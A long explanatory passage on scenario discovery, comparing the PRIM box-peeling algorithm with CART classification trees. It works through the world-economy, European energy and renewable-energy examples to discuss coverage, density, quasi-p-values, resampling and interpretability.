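The second ensemble had 286 runs of a model of the world economy, with factors that take two or three whole-number values. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen searched for the conditions behind each of five groups of runs. The two functions gave the same boxes for two of the groups until the density reached 1, and slightly different boxes for the other three. For one of those three, gain per run gave a box with coverage just under 0.6 and density just under 0.8. The nearest box from highest density had about 10% less coverage, and its density was higher by much less than 10%.

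In the third and most demanding test, Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen ran a model of the European energy system 20,000 times and looked for conditions in which a policy based on emissions trading performs poorly. The model has 46 uncertain factors of mixed type. The lifetimes of power plants are continuous, the year of a ban on nuclear power is an integer, and economic growth follows one of six scenarios. For each of nine technologies, the model also uses one of two assumptions about how physical limits slow its spread. Excluding one of those two assumptions removes about half of the runs in the box, so a search that did this repeatedly would discard runs as quickly as one that halves the data at each step.

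Highest density behaved much like that. Its trajectory had fewer boxes, with wide gaps in coverage between them, because it tended to remove whole categories. Gain per run and weighted gain mostly peeled continuous factors and dropped a category only when the increase in density justified the loss of runs. Both produced trajectories with better coverage and density than highest density did. The two differed little, though weighted gain kept categories somewhat longer, as the algebra suggests.

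A single ensemble with mixed factors is weak evidence of how large the benefit usually is, but the direction of the result is easier to trust because it follows from how the functions treat large slices. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen recommend either of the two more lenient functions as the default, and EMA Workbench uses gain per run by default. An analyst with many categorical factors could also follow Friedman and Fisher's suggestion to run both lenient functions and keep only the boxes that no other box beats.

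PRIM can also maximise or minimise other quantities. *Subgroup Discovery with the Cox Model* (2025) presents a version that removes the slice whose removal most reduces a measure of prediction error, and stops when no removal would reduce it. For ensembles that analysts have sorted into several groups, Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen wrote a function that gives a box a higher score when it contains fewer different groups, so that one search could replace a separate search for each group. On the 286 runs, the single search described some groups well but did not describe one of the five, which the separate searches had described.

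### How the search can go wrong

PRIM is a hill-climbing algorithm. At each step it picks the best immediate change to the current box, without checking whether a worse change now would lead to a better box later. It can therefore stop at a *local optimum*, a box that no single step improves even though a much better one exists elsewhere.

Suppose a water plan fails when the pipeline is late and economic growth is either very low, which leaves the water company short of money, or very high, which raises demand. The pipeline is late in 100 of 200 runs. Among those 100, the plan fails in the 20 with the lowest growth and the 20 with the highest. PRIM first removes the runs in which the pipeline is on time, which raises the density from 0.20 to 0.40. The slices at both ends of the growth range now contain only failures, so removing either one would lower the density. The 60 runs in which the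 plan succeeds are in the middle, and PRIM can only trim from the ends. With gain per run or weighted gain, the search stops here.

The resulting box has one restriction, "the pipeline is late", with a coverage of 1 and a density of 0.40. It merges two separate regions and the harmless space between them, and it doesn't show that growth matters. Two boxes with a density of 1 would describe the failures exactly, but covering can't find them because the first box already contains every case of interest.

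To reach the high-growth box, the algorithm would first have to remove the 20 failures at the low end. The density would fall from 0.40 to 0.25, then rise to 1 as the algorithm removed the harmless runs. The highest-density criterion has an advantage here because its score stays positive as long as the box contains any case of interest, so Kwakkel's code lets it continue through the drop in density. But it may also trim both ends in turn and lose failures from each, so the outcome is partly luck. It is more reliable to plot the cases of interest inside the box against each factor, including the factors the box doesn't restrict. Here the plot for growth would show two clusters with a gap between them, and the analyst could split the runs at the gap and search each part separately.

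Factors that matter only in combination cause a related problem. If a plan fails when two factors are both high or both low, every slice of either factor initially has about the same density as the whole box. The first few cuts therefore depend on chance variation in the sample, and those cuts determine which of the two regions the algorithm ends up in. Regions with slanted edges are also difficult to fit with a box, so some variants of PRIM rotate the axes.

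PRIM also tends to restrict factors that have no effect on the outcome. This happens mostly near the end of the trajectory, when each slice contains few runs and there are many slices to choose from. Suppose a box has 40 runs, 32 of them cases of interest, and already has the right limits on every factor that matters. A 5% slice has 2 runs. The chance that neither run in a given slice is a case of interest is 8/40 × 7/39, or about 3.6%. If the model has 20 irrelevant numerical factors, there are 40 such slices (two per factor), and the chance that at least one of them has no cases of interest is about 77%, treating the slices as independent. Removing that slice raises the density from 0.80 to 0.84, so PRIM removes it and the box gains a limit on an irrelevant factor.

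When two slices have the same score, the tie-breaking rule in Kwakkel's code selects the one that tightens an existing limit. This helps a little, but it has no effect when the slice on an irrelevant factor scores slightly higher.

Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen report that Lempert and colleagues noticed in 2008 that PRIM can restrict too many factors and can join separate regions. They add that the analyst's involvement can help with both problems. Kwakkel's code has a function that lets the analyst remove the limits on one factor and recalculate the box. In the example above, removing the unnecessary limit would bring back 2 runs and lower the density from 0.84 to 0.80. These changes are small enough to justify leaving the factor out of the description.

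## Finding regions with a classification tree

CART splits the runs in two at a value of one factor and keeps splitting the parts until they are pure or too small to divide. The splits form a tree with all the runs at its *root* and the undivided parts as its *leaves*. Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone published the method in 1984, fifteen years before Friedman and Fisher published PRIM.

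A good split separates the cases of interest from the other runs. CART usually measures this with *Gini impurity*, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each class in a group of runs. In a group with density d, the two shares are d and 1 − d, so

Gini impurity = 1 − d² − (1 − d)² = 2d(1 − d)

The impurity of a group is 0 when all or none of its runs are cases of interest, and it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half are. The score of a split is the average impurity of the two parts, weighted by the number of runs in each. *Decision Trees* gives this formula in the manual for scikit-learn, the software library that EMA Workbench uses for its version of CART.

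In the reservoir model with the threshold at 12 days, 4 of the 20 runs are cases of interest, so the impurity at the root is 2 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.320. Drought length has ten values, so it gives nine candidate splits, and the pipeline gives one more. The table shows five of these ten.

| Split | Cases and runs in one part | Cases and runs in the other | Weighted impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought of 1 month, or longer | 0 of 2 | 4 of 18 | 0.311 |
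| Drought up to 5 months, or longer | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.240 |
| Drought up to 6 months, or longer | 0 of 12 | 4 of 8 | **0.200** |
| Drought up to 7 months, or longer | 1 of 14 | 3 of 6 | 0.243 |
| Pipeline on time, or late | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.240 |

CART first splits the runs between 6 and 7 months of drought. The 12 runs with shorter droughts contain no cases of interest, so they form a leaf. Splitting the other 8 by whether the pipeline is late gives two pure leaves of 4 runs each. The leaf with a late pipeline and at least 7 months of drought is the box that PRIM reached after seven steps. CART needed only two splits because it can place a threshold anywhere in a factor's range, while PRIM trims a little from the ends.

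The procedure in full, without pruning, is:

```
grow(runs, depth):
    if all runs have the same label, or depth is at its maximum:
        make runs a leaf and return

    candidates = empty list
    for each factor:
        for each threshold between two neighbouring values:
            if both parts would reach the minimum leaf size:
                add the split to candidates
    if candidates is empty:
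        make runs a leaf and return

    best = candidate with the lowest weighted impurity
    grow(runs below the threshold in best, depth + 1)
    grow(runs above the threshold in best, depth + 1)
```

### Greedy and patient search

The two algorithms choose differently in the box of 200 runs from the previous section, 40 of which are cases of interest. The box's impurity is also 0.320. The candidates are a category of 80 runs with 6 cases of interest and a slice of 20 runs with none.

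| | Split off the category | Split off the slice |
|---|---|---|
| Impurity of the part split off | 0.139 | 0 |
| Impurity of the remaining runs | 0.406 | 0.346 |
| Calculation | 0.4 × 0.139 + 0.6 × 0.406 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.346 |
| Weighted impurity | **0.299** | 0.311 |

Of these two, CART takes the category, whereas PRIM takes the slice if it uses either of its lenient functions. With two classes, the fall in impurity simplifies to

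reduction = 2 × (share of runs in one part) × (share in the other) × (difference in density)²

The difference in density is about the same for both candidates, 0.208 for the category and 0.222 for the slice. But the product of the shares is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the category and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the slice. That product is largest for an even split, so CART tends to choose cuts that divide the runs into large parts, which makes it greedier than PRIM.

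A large cut does less immediate harm in a tree than in PRIM because CART keeps both parts of the data. The 6 cases of interest in the category stay in their own branch, where later splits may isolate them. But they now need a separate box, and if each leaf must have at least 10 runs, no leaf in that branch can have a density above 0.60.

CART never revises an earlier split. According to scikit-learn's manual, finding the best possible tree is computationally hard (NP-complete), so practical algorithms choose the best split at each step, which doesn't guarantee the best tree.

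CART can cut in the middle of a range, which solves one problem that PRIM could not. In the earlier example, a water plan failed when the pipeline was late and economic growth was very low or very high, and PRIM stopped at the 100 runs with a late pipeline. If growth is spread evenly across the ensemble, CART also separates the late pipeline first. It then splits off the 20 runs at one end of the growth range, which lowers the impurity among the 100 runs from 0.48 to 0.30, and the 20 at the other end, which lowers it to 0. The failures end up in two leaves with a density of 1, and the harmless runs between them form a third. When a plan fails only if two factors are both high or both low, CART has the same trouble as PRIM with its first step, because no single split looks useful.

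### Turning leaves into boxes

Each leaf is a box whose limits are the conditions on the path from the root, joined by "and". *Source code for emat.workbench.analysis.cart* (Kwakkel, 2015) starts with limits that contain every run and tightens one for each split on the path. If the path requires a drought longer than 3 months and then one longer than 6, only the 6-month limit matters, so a leaf four splits deep may restrict just two factors.

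Categorical inputs need an extra step because scikit-learn's version of CART doesn't accept them. Kwakkel's code turns each category into a yes-or-no column, so each split can separate only one category from the rest. A tree algorithm that handles categories directly can divide them into any two groups. *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees* (Loh, 2014) gives the number of ways to do this as 2^(m−1) − 1 for m categories, which is 31 for six growth scenarios.

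CART is biased toward factors with more possible splits. A continuous factor with 200 distinct values has 199 possible thresholds, while a yes-or-no factor has one. Loh points out that if neither factor affects the outcome, CART is more likely to split on the continuous one, because one of its many thresholds may look good by chance. An analyst therefore has more reason to doubt a weak split on a continuous factor than an equally weak split on a yes-or-no factor.

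CART doesn't try to maximize coverage. As Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, describes it, the algorithm minimizes impurity, and analysts consider coverage and interpretability afterwards. They have to decide which leaves to label "of interest" and then calculate coverage and density for the union of those leaves. Because the leaves of a tree can't overlap, this only requires adding up the counts. Suppose a tree divides 200 runs, 40 of them cases of interest, into five leaves:

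| Leaf | Runs | Cases of interest | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 0.02 |
| B | 40 | 4 | 0.10 |
| C | 24 | 9 | 0.38 |
| D | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |
| E | 16 | 13 | 0.81 |

The same tree gives quite different results under different labelling rules:

| Rule for "of interest" | Leaves | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density above the base rate of 0.20 | C, D, E | 34/40 = 0.85 | 34/60 = 0.57 |
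| Density above 0.50 | D, E | 25/40 = 0.63 | 25/36 = 0.69 |
| Density above 0.75 | E | 13/40 = 0.33 | 13/16 = 0.81 |

Machine-learning software normally labels a leaf with its largest class, which is the rule in the middle row. That rule is often too strict for scenario discovery. At a base rate of 2%, a leaf with a density of 0.30 concentrates the cases of interest fifteenfold, but the software would label it harmless. The choice of rule also matters in the renewable energy data, where EMA Workbench finds a leaf with a density of 0.43, more than four times the base rate. Any report of coverage and density from a tree should state which rule was used to label the leaves.

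If two leaves of interest come from the same final split, the analyst can drop that split and report a single box. For example, if leaves D and E differ only in whether demand is above or below some value, the limit on demand raises the density of one leaf but isn't needed to describe the two together.

### Settings that change the tree

The *minimum leaf size* keeps the tree from fitting chance patterns in tiny groups of runs, but a large minimum can hide a small region altogether. When cases of interest are rare, the minimum also limits the density that a leaf can reach, as PRIM's minimum mass does for a box. EMA Workbench's *cart* sets the minimum leaf size to 5% of all runs, the same as the minimum mass in its version of PRIM. That is 50 runs in an ensemble of 1,000, whereas the scikit-learn manual suggests starting with 5.

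The *maximum depth* is the largest number of splits between the root and a leaf. A tree of depth 3 has up to 8 leaves, each defined by at most three conditions, while a tree of depth 6 has up to 64. According to ter Horst and colleagues, analysts use depth as a rough measure of how interpretable a tree is. The scikit-learn manual advises starting with a depth of 3 to see how the tree fits the data, then increasing it.

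*Pruning* removes splits after the tree has grown. Earlier tree algorithms stopped when the next split improved the tree too little, and Loh credits Breiman and colleagues with instead growing a large tree and cutting it back. This helps in the reservoir model, where the first split lowers the impurity by 0.12, from 0.32 to 0.20, and the second lowers it by another 0.20. If each split had to lower the impurity by at least 0.15, the tree would stop growing before the first split and never reach the second.

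Pruning compares whole branches instead. For each possible smaller tree, it calculates

cost = total weighted impurity of the leaves + α × number of leaves

where α is the price of an extra leaf (it has nothing to do with PRIM's peeling fraction). With α at 0.15, the full reservoir tree costs 0 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.45, the tree with only the drought split costs 0.20 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.50, and the root alone costs 0.32 + 0.15 = 0.47. The full tree is cheapest, so both splits survive. Above 0.16, the root alone would be cheapest and pruning would remove the entire tree.

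Breiman and colleagues chose the amount of pruning by cross-validation, which means growing trees on part of the data and measuring their errors on the rest. The tree with the fewest errors doesn't necessarily give the most useful boxes. If only 2% of runs are cases of interest, a tree that labels none of the runs as cases of interest is wrong only 2% of the time. The online guide Uncertain Futures recommends using coverage and density to choose among the full tree and its pruned versions. Kwakkel's code doesn't prune by default, so only the minimum leaf size limits the tree unless the analyst also sets a maximum depth.

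*Class weights* make each case of interest count for more than one run. The scikit-learn manual recommends giving both classes the same total weight, because trees are otherwise biased towards the larger class. The original CART already allowed for unequal classes and unequal costs of error, as Loh (2015), in *Brief history of classification and regression trees*, notes. In an ensemble of 1,000 runs with 20 cases of interest, equal totals require a weight of 980/20 = 49 for each case. The weights can change which split CART prefers:

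| | Isolate a small, dense group | Remove half the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cases and runs in one part | 10 of 50 | 20 of 500 |
| Cases and runs in the other | 10 of 950 | 0 of 500 |
| Weighted impurity, every run counting once | **0.036** | 0.038 |
| Weighted impurity, every case counting 49 times | 0.366 | **0.329** |

Without the weights, CART isolates a group with a density of 0.20 but misses half of the 20 cases of interest. With the weights, it keeps all 20 together and discards the half of the input space that contains none. In this example, the weights make the search favor coverage over density.

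Class weights also change the leaf labels. When the two classes have equal total weight, cases of interest form the weighted majority in a leaf exactly when the leaf's unweighted density is above the base rate. In the five-leaf example, each case of interest would have a weight of 4, so those in leaf C would have a total weight of 36, against 15 for the other runs. The software would therefore label leaves C, D and E "of interest". The analyst should still calculate the reported density from the unweighted counts, which give 0.57 for those three leaves together.

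### More than two groups

A single tree can describe several classes of outcome at once, since Gini impurity works with any number of classes. A set of simulation runs with class shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an impurity of 1 − 0.25 − 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.62. When the analyst applies PRIM separately to each class, the boxes can overlap, and runs in the overlap then fit the descriptions of two classes. A tree avoids this because its regions do not overlap.

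Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen compared these approaches on the 286 runs of the world economy model IMACLIM-R mentioned earlier. Julie Rozenberg and colleagues had produced the runs by combining different assumptions about seven factors, including inequality, population, technology and people's behavior. They scored each run by how hard it would be to reduce emissions and to adapt to climate change. The runs were then grouped by score into the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, climate researchers' standard accounts of how society might develop, with a sixth group for runs that fitted none of them.

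Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen first applied PRIM once for each pathway. They then applied their single-search version, which removes the slice that most reduces Gini impurity per run removed. Finally, they grew a tree, which had 15 leaves. The table shows how many runs in the relevant boxes belonged to each pathway.

| Pathway | Separate PRIM searches | PRIM with Gini impurity | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
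| 1 | 31 of 47 | 24 of 31 | 34 of 47, in three leaves |
| 2 | 13 of 32 | no clear box | no clear box |
| 3 | 32 of 48 | 22 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| 4 | 21 of 24 | no box | 21 of 24 |
| 5 | 9 of 12 | no clear box | no clear box |

Only the separate searches described all five pathways, though the box for pathway 2 contained fewer than half of that pathway's 28 runs. For pathway 4, the tree found the same box as the separate search, and for pathway 3 it found the same box as the Gini version. For pathway 1, it captured three more runs than the separate search but needed three boxes instead of one.

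The tree may have missed pathway 5 because of its settings. The box from the separate search had 12 runs, and the tree's smallest leaf had 15. The Gini version of PRIM has a different weakness. It also gives high scores to boxes full of runs from a group that nobody wants to explain. In one of its boxes, 29 of the 42 runs belonged to the sixth group.

Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen found no clear winner and suggested using all three approaches and combining the insights. This is sensible when the searches take little time compared with the simulations, and agreement between two approaches is some evidence that a box doesn't depend on the algorithm. If there is time for only one approach and every group needs a description, this comparison favors separate PRIM searches, but it covers a single ensemble whose factors take only two or three values.

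Trees can also work without labels. For one numerical outcome, EMA Workbench's regression mode splits the runs so that outcomes within each leaf are similar. The analyst can see which leaves have high averages before choosing a threshold. A *multivariate regression tree* does the same for several outcomes at once. As UW Pressbooks' *Multivariate Regression Trees* explains, the splitting procedure is the same, but impurity is the sum of squared distances between each run and the average of its group.

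Suppose four runs give farm profits of (1, 5), (1, 3), (5, 1) and (5, 3) in two districts. Their average is (3, 3), and the squared distances from it add up to 24. If the first two runs have no upstream dam and the last two have one, splitting on the dam gives groups with averages of (1, 4) and (5, 2), and the squared distances from each group's own average add up to 4. The split identifies both a pattern of inequality and the input behind it. The scale of each outcome affects these distances, so the analyst has to decide whether to standardize the outcomes first.

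In *A novel concurrent approach for multiclass scenario discovery using Multivariate Regression Trees*, Jafino and Kwakkel (2021) used this method to study inequality in farm profits across Vietnam's Mekong Delta. They compared it with the usual approach of clustering first and searching afterwards. Both separated the patterns of inequality about equally well, but the tree separated the input conditions much better. The tree also produced more regions, so the analysts had more work to do to draw conclusions that policymakers could use.

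## Choosing a region: coverage, density and interpretability

PRIM gives the analyst a trajectory of boxes and CART gives a set of leaves, so the analyst still has to choose which region to report. The renewable energy data that Bryant and Lempert published in 2010 illustrate this choice well because the ensemble is small enough to follow by counting runs. The policy costs too much in 89 of the 882 runs, so the base rate is 0.10.

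Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen list the nine uncertain factors:

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Biofuel production cost | $67 to $134 per unit |
| Supply of low-cost biomass | 450 to 1,000 million tons |
| Biomass backstop price | $90 to $200 per ton |
| Biofuel yield | 80 to 100 gallons per ton |
| Elasticity of transport demand | −0.8 to −0.2 |
| Elasticity of oil supply | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Shift in the oil supply curve | −10% to 10% |
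| Electricity co-product | 0 to 2 kWh per gallon |
| Distribution of feedstock supply | 0 to 1 |

The backstop price is the price of additional biomass once the low-cost supply has run out. A demand elasticity of −0.2 means that a 10% rise in price cuts demand by about 2%, so at values near −0.2, people hardly reduce their driving when fuel gets more expensive.

### Two boxes from one trajectory

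The EMA Workbench tutorial runs PRIM on these data with a peeling fraction of 10%, to match the original study. The box at the end of the trajectory contains 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, so its density is 1.00. It misses the other 44 cases of interest, so its coverage is only 0.51, and it restricts six of the nine factors. PRIM could not have shrunk the box much further, because the minimum mass of 5% is just over 44 runs.

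Following Bryant and Lempert, the tutorial then goes back along the trajectory to box 21. This box restricts four factors and contains 87 runs, 67 of them cases of interest, which gives a coverage of 0.75 and a density of 0.77.

PRIM removes 42 runs between box 21 and the final box, and more than half of them (22) are cases of interest. The two additional factors also make the description longer. An analyst who needs conditions under which the policy always fails may accept these drawbacks. For most other purposes, box 21 looks like the better starting point. The next step is to check whether it needs all four of its limits.

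### Testing each limit

A *quasi-p-value* measures how surprising the density of a box would be if one of its limits were useless. Kwakkel's code computes it with a one-sided binomial test, following Bryant and Lempert. For each limit, the code removes only that limit and counts the runs in the wider box.

Take the limit on production cost, which confines box 21 to runs with a cost above $72.65. Without it, the box has 95 runs and 68 cases of interest, a density of 0.716. If the limit were useless, the 87 runs in box 21 would be like 87 independent draws, each with a probability of 0.716 of being a case of interest. The quasi-p-value is the probability that at least 67 of the 87 would be:

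quasi-p-value = Σ (87 choose k) × 0.716^k × 0.284^(87 − k), for k from 67 to 87 = 0.157

So a useless limit would do this well about one time in six. The table gives the values for all four limits. For the first three, the last column is the density of the wider box that would produce the quasi-p-value, found by working backwards.

| Limit in box 21 | Share of the range it excludes | Quasi-p-value | Density without this limit |
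|---|---|---|---|
| Demand elasticity between −0.422 and −0.2 | 63% | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 0.33 |
| Backstop price above $150 | 55% | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 0.42 |
| Low-cost biomass below 756 million tons | 44% | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | about 0.53 |
| Production cost above $72.65 | 8% | 0.157 | 0.72 |

The limit on demand elasticity does the most work. Without it, the density would fall from 0.77 to about a third.

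Quasi-p-values rest on assumptions that are "likely not actually met", according to the manual for sdtoolkit, the R package that Bryant wrote for scenario discovery. The main problem is that PRIM chose each limit because it raised the density in these same runs, whereas a binomial test assumes that the limit was fixed beforehand. Quasi-p-values are therefore too small. This hardly matters at 10⁻¹⁶, but a value of 0.03 is weak evidence for a limit.

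A limit with a value as high as 0.157 may still matter. The tutorial drops the limit on production cost as not significant because of that value, but the test has a second weakness, which works in the other direction. It has little power to detect a thin slice that really is different. Box 21 contains 87 of the 95 runs in the wider box, so the two densities can't differ by much, whatever the remaining 8 runs are like.

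Looking at those 8 runs directly is more informative. At the density of the wider box, about 6 of them should be cases of interest, but only 1 is. If 8 runs were picked at random from the 95, the chance of getting at most one case of interest would be about 1 in 2,000. PRIM could choose from up to 18 slices (two for each factor), so a slice with this few cases of interest would occur by chance perhaps once in 100 times at that step. Chance is therefore a possible explanation, but not the most likely one.

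The quasi-p-value also depends on the size of the ensemble. With ten times as many runs in the same proportions, the value for production cost would be about 0.0002 and the limit would count as highly significant, although its effect on the box's coverage and density would be the same.

### Resampling

A second check is whether PRIM restricts the same factors when it searches different runs. Kwakkel's code draws a random half of the ensemble, here 441 runs, and repeats the search on it. From the new trajectory it takes the box closest to box 21 in coverage and the box closest in density, and records which factors each one restricts. By default it does this for ten random halves.

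For box 21, the results are the same whether the match is on coverage or on density:

| Factor | Random halves in which PRIM restricts it |
|---|---|
| Supply of low-cost biomass | 10 of 10 |
| Elasticity of transport demand | 10 of 10 |
| Biomass backstop price | 10 of 10 |
| Biofuel production cost | 9 of 10 |
| Biofuel yield | 2 of 10 |
| Electricity co-product | 2 of 10 |
| The other three factors | 0 of 10 |

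This result separates the factors clearly, with four near the top and the rest near the bottom. Kwakkel has also shown a bad result, in a talk that used the same nine factors to illustrate PRIM's tendency to overfit. Every factor, even the shift in the oil supply curve, appeared in at least 50% of the resampled boxes when they were matched on coverage and at least 80% when they were matched on density. Percentages like these don't show which factors matter, so it is sensible to go back to an earlier box with fewer limits.

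The check records whether PRIM restricts a factor but not where it sets the limit, so a biomass limit of 600 million tons in one half and 900 million in another would count as agreement. Any two random halves also share about half their runs, so ten halves provide much less evidence than ten independent tests would. Agreement within one ensemble also does not replace testing on new runs.

### Dropping the limit on production cost

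The two checks give different results for production cost. Its quasi-p-value is poor, but PRIM restricts it in nine of the ten half-samples, and the count of the 8 excluded runs supports the resampling result. Very cheap biofuel probably keeps the policy affordable. This would fit the study the model comes from, RAND's *Impacts on U.S. Energy Expenditures and Greenhouse-Gas Emissions of Increasing Renewable-Energy Use*, which found that reaching 25% without much extra spending would take significant progress in renewable technology and biomass production.

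There is still a good case for dropping the limit on production cost, because it excludes only the cheapest 8% of the range. Without it, the box has 95 runs and 68 cases of interest, so coverage rises slightly, from 0.75 to 0.76, and density falls from 0.77 to 0.72. The description also becomes one clause shorter. An analyst could report this simpler box and mention separately that the policy usually remained affordable when biofuel was very cheap to produce. The analyst shouldn't tell the client that production cost makes no difference.

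The three remaining limits are easy to put into words. The policy tends to cost too much when all of these hold:

- Drivers barely respond to fuel prices, so that a 10% rise in price cuts demand by no more than about 4%.
- The country has less than about 756 million tons of cheap biomass.
- Further biomass costs more than about $150 per ton.

These conditions make sense together. The policy requires a fixed share of fuel to be renewable, so if people keep driving as prices rise, the amount of biofuel needed stays high. If cheap biomass is also scarce, producers have to buy a lot at the backstop price, and the cost then depends on that price. The policy is less likely to fail when only one or two of the conditions hold. An explanation like this isn't proof, since people can find one for almost any box, but a box that nobody can explain deserves suspicion.

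### Why the second search failed

The tutorial's second search covers the 787 runs outside the three-factor box, 21 of which are cases of interest. It fails because the best box has a value of 0.354, below the 0.8 threshold.

Both numbers are densities, although the tutorial describes them as coverage. Kwakkel's code defines the threshold as the minimum density of the last box on the trajectory. The value 0.354 also cannot be a coverage, because no whole number of cases out of 21 or 89 gives it, but as a density it is 17 ÷ 48.

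PRIM had found a box of 48 runs that contained 17 of the 21 missing cases, a density 13 times that of all the remaining runs, but the software discarded it without printing its limits. No second box could have met the density threshold. With a minimum mass of 5%, a box needs about 45 runs, so even one that held all 21 cases would have had a density of at most 21/45, or 0.47.

The remaining failures may have a pattern despite the message. The two PRIM boxes together would contain 143 runs, including 85 of the 89 cases of interest, which gives a coverage of 0.96 and a density of 0.59. The second box's usefulness depends on its limits. It may restrict five factors that make no sense together, and its 17 cases are few enough that chance could have shaped it. But it would take little effort to lower the threshold to 0.3, run the search again and inspect the box. After the first box, a density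 threshold should account for how many cases are left to find.

### The same runs in a tree

The tutorial also applies CART to the 882 runs, with a minimum leaf size of 5%. The tree has eight leaves:

| Leaf | Demand elasticity | Backstop price | Biofuel yield | Cases of interest | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 to −0.439 | any | below 81.6 | 1 of 46 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −0.8 to −0.439 | any | above 81.6 | 0 of 482 | 0.00 |
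| 3 | −0.439 to −0.317 | below $144 | any | 0 of 91 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.439 to −0.317 | $144 to $171 | any | 4 of 44 | 0.09 |
| 5 | −0.439 to −0.317 | above $171 | any | 20 of 46 | 0.43 |
| 6 | −0.317 to −0.2 | below $148 | below 89.0 | 10 of 44 | 0.23 |
| 7 | −0.317 to −0.2 | below $148 | above 89.0 | 0 of 45 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −0.317 to −0.2 | above $148 | any | 54 of 84 | 0.64 |

Leaf 8 is the best single region, with a coverage of 0.61 and a density of 0.64. Adding leaf 5 gives 74 cases of interest in 130 runs, a density of 0.57. Adding leaf 6 as well gives 84 in 174, a density of 0.48. No other leaf has a density above the base rate.

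The tree contains some information that the PRIM box doesn't. Leaves 1 and 2 show that the policy failed in only 1 of the 528 runs in which demand elasticity was stronger than −0.439. Those runs make up well over half of the ensemble, and a single threshold identifies them. Leaves 5 and 8 show that when drivers respond a little more to prices, the backstop price has to be higher before the policy starts to fail. A single box can't express this, because its limit on one factor is the same at every value of the others.

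The supply of cheap biomass doesn't appear in the tree, although PRIM restricted it in all ten random halves. An analyst who used only CART might have left it out of the scenario.

### Comparing the options

Here are all the candidates so far, along with the region that restricts only demand elasticity, to values weaker than −0.439:

| Region | Boxes | Factors restricted | Cases of interest | Coverage | Density |
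|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIM, last box | 1 | 6 | 45 of 45 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| PRIM, box 21 | 1 | 4 | 67 of 87 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| PRIM, three-factor box | 1 | 3 | 68 of 95 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| PRIM, three-factor box and discarded second box | 2 | unknown | 85 of 143 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| CART, leaf 8 | 1 | 2 | 54 of 84 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| CART, leaves 5 and 8 | 2 | 2 | 74 of 130 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| CART, leaves 5, 6 and 8 | 3 | 3 | 84 of 174 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
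| Demand elasticity only | 1 | 1 | 88 of 354 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Whole input space | 1 | 0 | 89 of 882 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

One region *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. On coverage and density alone, the three-factor box dominates leaf 8, and the two PRIM boxes together dominate the three leaves. If the number of factors also counts, the three-factor box no longer dominates leaf 8, which needs only two. There is no formula for making such trade-offs, so Bryant recommended algorithms that offer a range of regions, none of which dominates another.

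Which region to choose depends on how it will be used. An agency that wants to monitor the conditions and step in before the policy becomes too expensive should favor coverage, because its main worry is missing a failure. If it used the three leaves as its warning criteria, it would catch 84 of the 89 failures, although slightly more than half of its alerts would be false alarms.

A region that will be turned into a narrative needs high density, because the policy should usually cost too much under the conditions the narrative describes. It does so in 72% of the runs in the three-factor box, but in only 48% of those in the three leaves. PRIM's last box is convenient for a stress test, in which planners try a revised policy on examples of failure, because every run in it is a failure. But those 45 runs are a narrow sample of the ways to fail, and a revision that fixes all of them might not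 help with the other 44 failures.

Somebody who can say how bad a missed failure is compared with a false alarm can be more exact. Let r be the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one missed failure. Then

harm = r × (cases of interest outside the region) + (other runs inside the region)

With r = 5, box 21 scores 5 × 22 + 20 = 130, the three leaves score 5 × 5 + 90 = 115, and the two PRIM boxes score 5 × 4 + 58 = 78. The table shows which listed region leads to the least harm at each value of r.

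| Value of r | Region with the least harm |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | PRIM, last box |
| 0.9 to 2.1 | PRIM, box 21 |
| 2.1 to 69 | PRIM, three-factor box and discarded second box |
| 69 to 527 | Demand elasticity only |
| Above 527 | Whole input space |

If the second box turns out to be unusable, the three leaves take over from box 21 when r reaches 4.1.

By the same reasoning, keeping a slice in the box reduces the harm if the slice's density is above 1/(1 + r). In the slice with very cheap biofuel, 1 run in 8 is a case of interest, so keeping that slice reduces the harm only if a missed failure is more than 7 times as bad as a false alarm.

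These calculations count every run equally. For a real warning system, the agency would have to weight the runs by probability, as described earlier, and this would change the values of r at which one region becomes better than another.

The three-factor box doesn't appear in the second table because it isn't the best choice at any value of r. Its advantage over box 21 is that it is shorter, which the formula doesn't measure. At r = 2 the harm is 69 for the three-factor box and 64 for box 21, so dropping the fourth factor adds as much harm as five more false alarms. Most people would probably accept that for a simpler description, though it is hard to say how much simpler it is.

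### Measuring interpretability

The usual stand-ins for interpretability are the counts of restricted factors and regions and, for CART, the depth of the tree. Ter Horst and colleagues add the number of factors in each split, for variants of CART that split on weighted sums of several factors. They also suggest using several measures together, and they mention aggregates such as the F-score, which for scenario discovery is

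F = 2 × coverage × density ÷ (coverage + density)

Box 21 has the highest F-score of the regions above, at 0.76, followed by the three-factor box at 0.74. The F-score combines only coverage and density, so it helps with the trade-off between those two but doesn't account for interpretability.

The renewable energy example shows that the counts can be a poor measure of how much a reader has to take in. Six of the tree's eight leaves restrict only two factors, even though the tree is four splits deep. Leaves 5 and 8 count as two regions, but one sentence describes both: the policy fails when drivers respond weakly to prices and further biomass is expensive, and the weaker their response, the lower the biomass price at which it starts to fail. The three-factor box counts as one region, but two of its factors need explaining before most people can use them.

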